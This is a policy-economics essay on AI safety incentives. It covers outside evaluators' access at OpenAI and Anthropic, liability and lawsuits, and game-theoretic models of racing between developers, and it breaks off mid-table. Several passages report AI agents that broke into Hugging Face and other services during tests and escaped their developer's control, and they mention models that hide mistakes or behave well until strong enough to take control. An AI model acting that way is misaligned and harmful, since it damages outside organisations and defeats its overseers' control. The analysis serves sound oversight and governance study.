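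Anthropic's terms for METR are better for the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, and that METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. But no other evaluator gets such generous terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

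The worst restriction on publication at OpenAI is the one on Transluce, which could not tell the public if it found something alarming in a model that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters because developers run their newest models internally before customers get them, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage before anyone has bought it. Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has more power than any customer to act on it.

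Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing good assessors, but also that it has not kept its chief executive's promise.

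*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety tests don't work, because customers may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

Even an assessor with generous access has far too much to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit got six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Anthropic had the same problem when it searched its 481 million records, and used Claude to review the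 9.2 million that looked suspicious. If a model had learned to hide its mistakes, similar models might be poor at finding them.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees can tell an assessor where to look, but only if they feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the company insisted the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

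The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on its major models, resigned the same week and said that AI companies were not being careful enough (resignation essay quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

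The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and a developer that cannot trust its staff with them may give outsiders less access. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could weaken audits, because employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator may say less to the next evaluator.

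### Can private standards improve quickly?

Buyers who can't judge an AI system usually can't judge its auditor either, so the auditing market has its own lemons problem. Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and a cheap, superficial audit looks much like a thorough one to a customer who mainly wants the certificate. In *Going pro?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considers whether AI assurance should become a profession with recognised qualifications, and doubts that market forces alone will produce a competent one. The UK government has proposed a code of ethics and a skills framework for the field, both voluntary at first.

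Private standards have worked before. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical goods in the 1890s with money from insurers, who wanted to pay fewer fire claims. Many American shops and builders came to require its mark, decades before the country had a federal agency for product safety.

Private standards can also change faster than official ones. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". By the end of 2026, outsiders working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic had the right to publish their own reports. The AI Evaluator Forum has written a private standard, AEF-1, on the conditions evaluators need, and Transluce will use it to describe the limits on its work at OpenAI. By contrast, European standards bodies missed a 2025 deadline for the technical standards meant to support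 the EU's AI Act.

These are real improvements, and a law passed in 2024 would probably not have anticipated them. But customers did little to bring them about. The improvements came after a series of break-ins, public alarm and a White House accord in which the developers promised independent assessments. The developers also decide which assessors to admit and on what terms, so a developer that dislikes a report can give its writers less access next time.

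## Who pays when AI harms people outside the sale?

Customers can stop paying for an AI system they distrust, but people who never bought it don't have that power. In the best-known cases so far, these people seem to have borne much of the cost of the harm themselves.

### Fake intimate images

Some software turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The customer gets what they paid for, while the person in the photograph is humiliated and has to persuade every website that copied the picture to take it down. A bank buys a filter to prevent leaks because leaks hurt its business, but a filter on this software would block what its customers want. Competition makes matters worse, since a rival with more convincing fakes will attract more customers.

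Bengio and colleagues report that such images are a well-documented problem, but that there is little systematic data on how common or harmful they are. Demand is large. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made such images, and said the sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months.

Victims often have nobody worth suing. The person who made the image may be a schoolmate with no money, and the website may hide its owner or operate from abroad. The developer of the model may have given it away years earlier and be unable to take it back. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish these images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, which moves part of the cost of removal to the platforms. Courts must also order convicted offenders to pay their victims restitution, but the act does not give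 victims a right to sue.

### The break-ins of 2026

The organisations that AI models broke into during tests in 2026 weren't part of any sale either. Anthropic says it has notified those affected by its four cases. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and at least four other services. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. An alert doesn't mean that the organisation suffered damage.

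Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its network, according to a BBC report republished by Hiru News. OpenAI also spent an estimated $4 million to $15 million on computing time for its investigation, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). But that money went on finding out what OpenAI's own models had done, and some of it may have come from the existing research budget.

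Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, decided not to sue OpenAI and instead asked it to publish full records of what its models did and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber-defence researchers. By the end of July OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither, according to Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. OpenAI said it was helping Hugging Face and taking part in the forensic investigation, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber-defence, ten times what Delangue had asked for, but this was meant for essential services and OpenAI chose the terms.

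Meta blamed Irregular, the startup running its test, according to Anews' *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). If the damage is large, a victim's claim against a small startup is worth much less than a claim against Meta.

In September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to keeping their models from hacking other people's systems. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It therefore gives future victims no new way to get compensation.

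### How liability can return the cost

Suppose a developer could cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 10% to 2% by spending $1 million to isolate its tests better. A break-in would do $20 million of damage to an outside company, so the precaution prevents $1.6 million of expected harm. If the developer never pays for the damage, it has no financial reason to spend the money. If it must compensate the victim in full, spending $1 million reduces its expected compensation by $1.6 million. The developer then has a financial reason to take the precaution even if nobody there cares about the victim and no regulator understands how to isolate a test.

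In most accident cases, US law makes the victim prove that the company was careless. That is hard when the evidence is on the developer's computers and few outsiders know which precautions were available. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who doubts that lawsuits can deal with diffuse harm, would replace this rule with strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. This gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises his plan, which also includes compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

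Lawyers disagree somewhat about how existing law treats a break-in that no person ordered. The law firm Clyde & Co expects responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the model (*When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026). Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes more uncertainty, at least under laws against computer crime, but adds that the next company in OpenAI's position may find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the danger. If so, later victims will have a stronger case than the first ones did.

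### Where liability fails

The victim of an AI-written fraudulent email can't tell from the email which model wrote it. Even if the victim knows, the developer can blame the criminal, and the business that supplied the chatbot can blame the developer. If victims of break-ins could prove their case only a quarter of the time, better isolation would save the developer $400,000 in damages instead of $1.6 million, so it would no longer be worth spending $1 million on. Liability is even harder to assign for a slow loss of trust in news or photographs, because no one can say how much of it any company caused.

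Delay weakens liability too. A company that expects a 10% yearly return will treat a $100 million payment due in 20 years as a cost of about $15 million today. By then, the managers responsible may have left and the company may have gone bankrupt. Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, when people who had breathed the dust decades earlier were falling ill. The trust set up to pay them ran short of money, and since the mid-1990s it has paid most claimants roughly 5 to 10% of the value of their claims.

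A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. Suppose a $20 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

- Society saves 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion in expectation, so the precaution is easily worth its price.
- A company that can lose at most $1 trillion saves itself 0.5% of that, or $5 billion, so it doesn't pay.

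The company would make this choice even if victims were certain to win in court, everyone agreed on the odds and the damages were due the next day. The precaution would become profitable only if the company had more than $4 trillion to lose. By this logic, a large company with many other businesses has more reason to be careful than a startup that makes only AI models. But the large company can weaken that incentive by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

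### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that compensation would be impossible. A court cannot collect $10 trillion after a disaster, for example. It might be able to collect a smaller sum earlier, so he proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. The extra damages would reflect the risk the developer took with everyone else's lives and property.

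In the example above, the company's $1 trillion leaves $9 trillion of the harm uncovered, or $90 billion in expected harm at a 1% chance of disaster. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a near miss, and that the precaution halves both chances. If a court charges the company $450 billion for a near miss, its expected payment is $90 billion, which equals the uncovered expected harm. The precaution now saves the company an expected $45 billion in punitive damages as well as the original $5 billion. The $50 billion total equals what the precaution saves society, so the company buys it.

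The arithmetic is less kind when near misses are rare:

| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed | Most a court could collect | Company's saving from the precaution | Does it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $450 billion | $450 billion | $50 billion | Yes |
| 5% | $1.8 trillion | $1 trillion | $30 billion | Yes |
| 2% | $4.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $15 billion | No |
| None | – | – | $5 billion | No |

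With these numbers, the proposal works only if near misses are more than three times as likely as the disaster. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his plan deters large disasters only if they are linked to smaller and likelier ones. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would not cause smaller disasters first. Writing for LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, Weil also acknowledges that a developer that pushes its rivals to hurry cannot sensibly be held liable for the accidents they then cause.

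A company might also prevent the near misses that serve as warnings without making a disaster less likely. In the first row of the table, a cheap fix that stopped every near miss in this way would save the company $90 billion. Weil proposes making the damages depend on how far preventing the small accident would also prevent the large one. That is the right principle, but to apply it, a jury would have to settle a question that divides AI researchers. Even the probability of disaster is in dispute. If a jury believed it was 0.1% instead of 1%, the damages for the same accident would fall from $450 billion to $45 billion.

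Punitive damages on this scale would also make developers less eager to find their own near misses. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by searching its own records, but a company that might owe hundreds of billions of dollars for what it found could decide not to look. The damages would probably have to come with a duty to keep records and report incidents. In an interview published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by AI agents, though his reason was that everyone could then learn from them.

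American courts could not simply adopt the plan. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of much more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. For a near miss that did $50 million of damage, nine times the compensation would be $450 million, a thousandth of what the example requires. The Court has sometimes taken into account harm that a defendant could have caused but didn't. Weil could use this to argue for larger awards, but the argument has very little chance of justifying sums like these.

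Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. Weil has the better argument for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim is known and the developer can afford to pay. But liability can do very little about a disaster that comes without warning, so the other three are right to want something that works beforehand.

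### Tests of existing law

Hugging Face decided not to sue, but OpenAI still faces a lawsuit. The suit, filed in September 2026, asks a judge to stop the company's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the case has no merit. A group of 15 states has also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

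California went further and sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI tested its models unsafely and that agents escaped the company's control more than 80 times (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). The Munich Eye's *California sues OpenAI over alleged safety failures linked to cyberattack* reports that the state filed its complaint in a San Francisco state court and accuses the company of putting the public at risk. State officials can bring such a case even when the direct victim would rather stay on good terms with the developer.

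The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is trying a different approach. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to its models' design.

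The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. The power over deception is easier to apply. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests its models safely, the FTC can act on the false statement, and outsiders benefit from the better testing that follows. It would be harder to use this power against a company that promised nothing. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so a successful case would probably change how developers behave without compensating anyone they had harmed.

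On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models before the worst harm happens. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

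A court order to stop would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it works just as well against a company that could never pay the damages. But it would be hard to persuade a judge to grant one. Private plaintiffs under California's main law on unfair competition must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the complaint is mostly about a disaster that hasn't happened. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry. The nonprofits' case is unlikely to succeed, but it concerns the harm that matters most, while the cases about Hugging Face concern harm that a large company could easily pay for.

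### Why safety research lacks buyers

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is a public good once it is published. Whoever paid for it has no good way to charge other developers who use it.

Suppose a study costs $100 million and would be worth $30 million to each of five developers, because their models would fail less often. The study would be worth $150 million to them in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $70 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The $150 million excludes the benefit to other people the safer models would protect.

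The developer could keep the method secret and advertise a safer model. That would give it more reason to do the research, but its rivals' models would remain as dangerous as before, and any one of them might still cause a catastrophe. A patent would in theory let the developer publish the method and still charge for it, but the developer would struggle to enforce the patent because it can't see how its rivals train their models.

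Ordinary people face the same problem. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which comes to $34 trillion for about 340 million Americans. But someone who gave $100,000 to safety researchers would hardly reduce their own risk, and nearly all of the small benefit would go to strangers, so people can value safety very highly and still buy almost none of it. A government can solve this by taxing everyone at once.

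Jones compares the danger with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. In his main example, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk if AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over ten years and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in nearly all the others.

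Nobody has a reliable total for what the world spends on AI safety, partly because developers don't publish full accounts of their safety work. The $250 million a year that Apart cited is old and probably too low. It comes to less than 0.001% of US GDP. Even 100 times that amount would be under 0.1% of GDP, less than a tenth of what Jones's model supports in most simulations.

So few people know how to do safety research that it would be hard to spend 8% of GDP on it well. But most of what Americans "spent" on COVID-19 was output lost while they stayed at home, and delaying a dangerous model would also mean giving up output. Jones thinks AI companies' actions have such large externalities that the market outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some people could be better off without anyone being worse off. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on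 safety research.

### When companies pay without a court order

Defenders of markets can fairly reply that companies benefit from one another's safety. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American power companies founded an institute to inspect each other's reactors, because another accident anywhere might have closed them all. AI developers have a similar interest. The FTC's inquiry reached people at several companies, and Anthropic searched its own test records only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and some philanthropists created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The fund shows that rivals can pay for a public good together, though the sum is tiny compared with what they spend building models. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a government regulator.

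Bargaining can also address some external harm. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining is easy, the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it can agree on how much to allow without the government deciding for them. A developer that wants to test a model's hacking skills on a real network could pay a business for permission. Many companies already invite human hackers to look for weaknesses and reward them for what they find. These deals work because both sides know each other and agree in advance. Delangue made his request after the damage and had already ruled out a lawsuit, so OpenAI had little to lose by refusing. Bargaining also can't address a risk of extinction, because a developer would have to negotiate with eight billion people.

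Reputation probably did more than bargaining after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the incident to affect the share price. The company described the break-in in detail at a security conference, where one of its engineers said that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". That is a significant sacrifice for a frontier developer, and no court had ordered it. But this pressure depended on Hugging Face noticing and reporting the attack. A victim with weaker security might never have known about it, and OpenAI's reputation would not have suffered.

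So the reply holds best for harm that people can see and trace to a company, and that is small compared with the company's value. Reputation cannot make the $20 billion precaution worthwhile for a company worth $1 trillion, because the company can lose no more than $1 trillion, whether to courts or to departing customers. If the disaster would ruin five such companies, the precaution would save them $25 billion in total, so they would gain by sharing its cost. But a company that paid for it alone would save itself only $5 billion, so the five would need an agreement that none could profitably abandon.

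## Does competition between AI developers make them less careful?

Competition can make AI developers less careful even when all of them would prefer a slower, safer race. A company that slows down suffers all the losses from falling behind, but shares the benefit of a lower risk of disaster with its rivals and everyone else. Economists published several formal models of this problem in 2026. They agree that competition tends to push companies to take more risk than they would choose together, but disagree about whether companies can hold back without a government forcing them to.

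### Two companies in a race

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pace or race, and that they will divide profits of $100 billion. If they go at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. But racing brings some chance of a disaster that wipes out both developers' profits. For simplicity, that chance is the same whether one races or both do. The table shows what each developer can expect to earn.

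| | 10% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | $50 billion each | $50 billion each |
| Only one races | $72 billion for the racer, $18 billion for the other | $48 billion for the racer, $12 billion for the other |
| Both race | $45 billion each | $30 billion each |

When the chance of disaster is 10%, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. It earns $72 billion instead of $50 billion if its rival paces, and $45 billion instead of $18 billion if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and earn $45 billion each, although each would earn $50 billion if both paced.

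At a 40% chance of disaster, a company whose rival paces would be $2 billion worse off racing, so two companies that trust each other will both pace. But a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because $30 billion is better than $12 billion. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will chase a hare instead if they expect the other to leave. With these numbers, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 37.5%.

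In this game, a company never gains by pacing while its rival races, however high the risk, unless disaster is certain. A disaster would ruin both companies whoever caused it, so the risk reduces the $50 billion and the $20 billion in the same proportion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same thing in a more elaborate model of when to deploy a dangerous AI system. The risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about timing, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone.

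*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which a developer that always takes the unsafe option may lose everything, while a safe rival keeps what it has earned. If the chance of that loss is below about 52%, both developers will be unsafe. If it is above about 92%, both will be safe. In between, each does whatever it expects the other to do. This supports the case for making careless companies liable.

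### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think slowing down is too risky for anyone often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. RAND, a US research organisation, modelled the decision whether to accelerate as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and dangers such as losing control of the technology. Its model suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that the label is wrong for anyone who takes the danger seriously enough. Suppose that winning is worth W to a developer, a catastrophe would cost it D, and nothing changes if nobody builds the AI. If the AI would cause a catastrophe with probability p, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth (1 − p)W − pD. That is less than zero, so stopping is better, if

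p > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the developer should stop when the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, provided its rival stops too. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. On this view, an agreement to stop wouldn't require either developer to act against its own interest. The hard part is letting each side check that the other has stopped.

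This argument is good for people who fear extinction but weaker for companies that seek only profit, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If winning would double its value, it would lose as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning, so it should stop only when the probability of catastrophe, p, is above 50%. If winning would multiply its value by five, the threshold is 80%. The race could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for a company but a stag hunt for its chief executive, who would die in the catastrophe. Even the chief executive may value winning very highly if they hope that advanced AI will save them from dying of old age.

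The incentive to race also depends on how much racing helps. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In its model, racing helps less when nobody knows which technical approach will work. If only one of two evenly matched countries races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% when uncertainty is 0.15 on the model's scale, but only to 57% when uncertainty is 0.5.

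*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing is the best choice if its supporters have ranked the possible outcomes correctly, but argues that they haven't. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The paper argues that racing sacrifices safety, that its benefits may be smaller than supposed, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The last point exposes a weakness in the two-company table, where each company chooses once and can't react to the other. Real developers can watch each other for years and change course.

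### More competitors

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, "Racing to the precipice", in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams, and more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. Knowing more about each other's progress also increases the danger, partly because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking slightly fewer precautions could put it ahead.

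In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. The paper finds that dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. One reason is that a company's safety work matters only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals, while extra speed could take the win from any of them.

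With enough competitors, companies keep racing to build AGI even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the first company to build it, and a catastrophe would destroy each company's existing $50 billion business.

- With two companies and a 20% chance of catastrophe, each has a 40% chance of winning safely. It expects to gain $40 billion and lose $10 billion, so it comes out $30 billion ahead.
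- With ten companies and a 40% chance of catastrophe, each has a 6% chance of winning safely. It expects to gain $6 billion and lose $20 billion, so it comes out $14 billion behind.

All ten companies would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that dropped out would still face the catastrophe the other nine might cause. If its exit hardly changed the risk, it would expect to lose $20 billion by dropping out, compared with $14 billion by continuing, so it continues.

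This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the danger and ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A chief executive may therefore sincerely want regulation without being public-spirited.

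Giving each company more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. When there are few companies, more resources can make AGI safer, because companies spend part of them on safety. Beyond the critical number of companies, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. A tax on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many companies and increase it when there are few.

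### The advantage of releasing first

A company has a first-mover advantage if it gets a lasting benefit from releasing a technology before its rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons to expect one in AI. An early release brings in users, whose questions and corrections help improve the system. A developer with better AI can use it to build the next version faster. And customers whose AI agent has learned their habits don't like to start again with another.

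In one model, two companies can each release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the company withdraws the system and pays for part of the harm. Suppose a safe system earns $100 million in each period, an unsafe one costs its developer $450 million in liability, and 20% of systems are unsafe. A company that releases immediately would then earn an average of $80 million in the first period and pay an average of $90 million in liability, for a loss of $10 million. If testing would reveal for certain whether a system is safe, the two companies would maximise their joint profit by waiting.

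But suppose a company that releases first keeps 65% of the market when its rival arrives later, instead of the usual 50%. The head start is worth $15 million, provided both systems are safe, since otherwise the companies won't be competing later. The result depends on how similar the systems are:

- If the two systems are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, they are both safe 80% of the time. The head start is worth $12 million on average, more than the $10 million loss, so both companies release immediately.
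- If the risks are unrelated, both systems are safe only 64% of the time, and the head start is worth $9.6 million. Neither company would release early on its own. But if both do, they split the market and the loss, so each loses only $5 million and avoids arriving second. Each will therefore release early if it expects the other to.

Choi and colleagues call both results a race to the bottom, because both companies release early even though together they would earn more by waiting. They attribute the second result to fear of missing out. Their finding about similar technologies is worrying, because many AI systems are built in much the same way and may share the same faults.

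Competition can also make companies hold back. If the systems are alike and testing is poor, a company can learn a lot by letting its rival release first and seeing what goes wrong. Both may then wait, even though they would earn more together if both released immediately. Choi and colleagues treat this delay as a distortion, but it may be good for everyone else. They find that if a disaster would do enough harm to society, and later profits aren't weighted much more heavily than present ones, it is best for neither company to release early.

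They also work out when a company with no rivals would release a system exactly when society would want it to:

unpaid harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

Consumer surplus is what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Suppose an unsafe system would do $100 million of damage, of which the company would pay $20 million. A safe system would give customers a surplus of $40 million and the company a profit of $10 million. The company would then bear a fifth of the harm and receive a fifth of the $50 million total benefit, so it would weigh harm against benefit as society would.

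If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would be too cautious, because it would receive only a fifth of the benefit. If it paid only $10 million, it would release too early. The right liability is therefore a fifth of the harm, which is somewhat easier to collect than the full amount. But a fifth of a $10 trillion disaster is $2 trillion, more than almost any company could pay. Setting liability correctly also doesn't remove the first-mover advantage, so two competing companies might still release too early.

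In the model, companies can withdraw a dangerous system before it does any more harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

### Pacing without a government

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two companies that care only about profit could agree to slow down without government help. In their model, each company can see what its rival is doing and change its own speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, measured as a share of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once AI advances beyond that point, both companies face a hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster might end both their profits for good.

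A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves at top speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only g times that rate, but they face no danger. When the hazard is constant, pacing together is more profitable than racing together if

hazard > (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose α − β is 0.06 and g is 0.5. Profits then grow by 6% a year if the companies race and by 3% if they pace. Racing therefore adds three percentage points of growth, and is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 0.03, or roughly a 3% chance of disaster each year.

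That is not very reassuring for society, because at a hazard of 0.02 the companies would race, with an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. The cut-off also rises with the profits at stake. If racing made profits grow by 20% a year, the companies would race at any hazard below 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted some of the harm to society.

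Each company may still race above the cut-off. The danger depends on the most advanced AI, whoever owns it, so a company that slows down and is overtaken by its rival loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, because its rival never slows down, though both would earn more if both slowed down.

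To see how much expectations matter, suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.04:

| Yearly hazard | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | They race |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | They race if they expect a race, and can pace if they expect pacing |
| Above 0.05 | They can pace, and constant racing is no longer stable |

The upper limit is (1 − g)α. Above it, a company that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows, because the leader's own speed determines the danger until the rival catches up. The simple two-company table leaves out this reason to slow because it has no leader.

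In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both companies pacing. Each company paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other speeds up. If the other would notice and respond immediately, neither gains by speeding up, because that starts a race, which both like less than pacing.

This threat is weaker when companies can hide their progress. A company that improves its AI in secret for a year before releasing it gets a year's head start before its rival responds, and it may keep that lead. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10% a year, pacing at a hazard of 0.032 works only if companies can hide their progress for no more than about 18 months. At a hazard of 0.04, the limit rises to nine years. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. But AI profits may respond to new capabilities much faster than in this example. If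 every rate were ten times as high, the two limits would be about two months and eleven months.

Outside evaluators such as METR could help by confirming to a company's rivals that the company had not secretly sped up development, which would give the rivals less reason to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this use for evaluators who work inside AI developers, though METR's current job at Anthropic is to assess risk.

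When Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy to their model, they assume that AI systems create no danger until release. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI systems can be dangerous before then.

### Why a race might take 18 months instead of 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI companies. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can do the engineering work of building AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. The danger grows with the AI's capability and with the speed of progress, but safety research gradually reduces it. A catastrophe caused by any company ruins all three.

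When the companies race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule that maximises their joint profit, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

Gan explains the gap by comparing how much safer one more month of delay must make the period before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, a month of delay only has to reduce the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, to make up for profits arriving later. A racing company requires about 8.25 points:

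- It requires the same 0.25 points for the later profits.
- It requires another 0.5 points because it counts only its own loss in a catastrophe and ignores the losses of its two rivals.
- It requires another 7.5 points because a month's delay reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize.

Gan then removes the contest and the ignored harm separately. To remove the contest, Gan awards the prize by a lottery that speed can't influence. To remove the ignored harm, Gan makes each company count all the danger its own research creates.

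| What drives the companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
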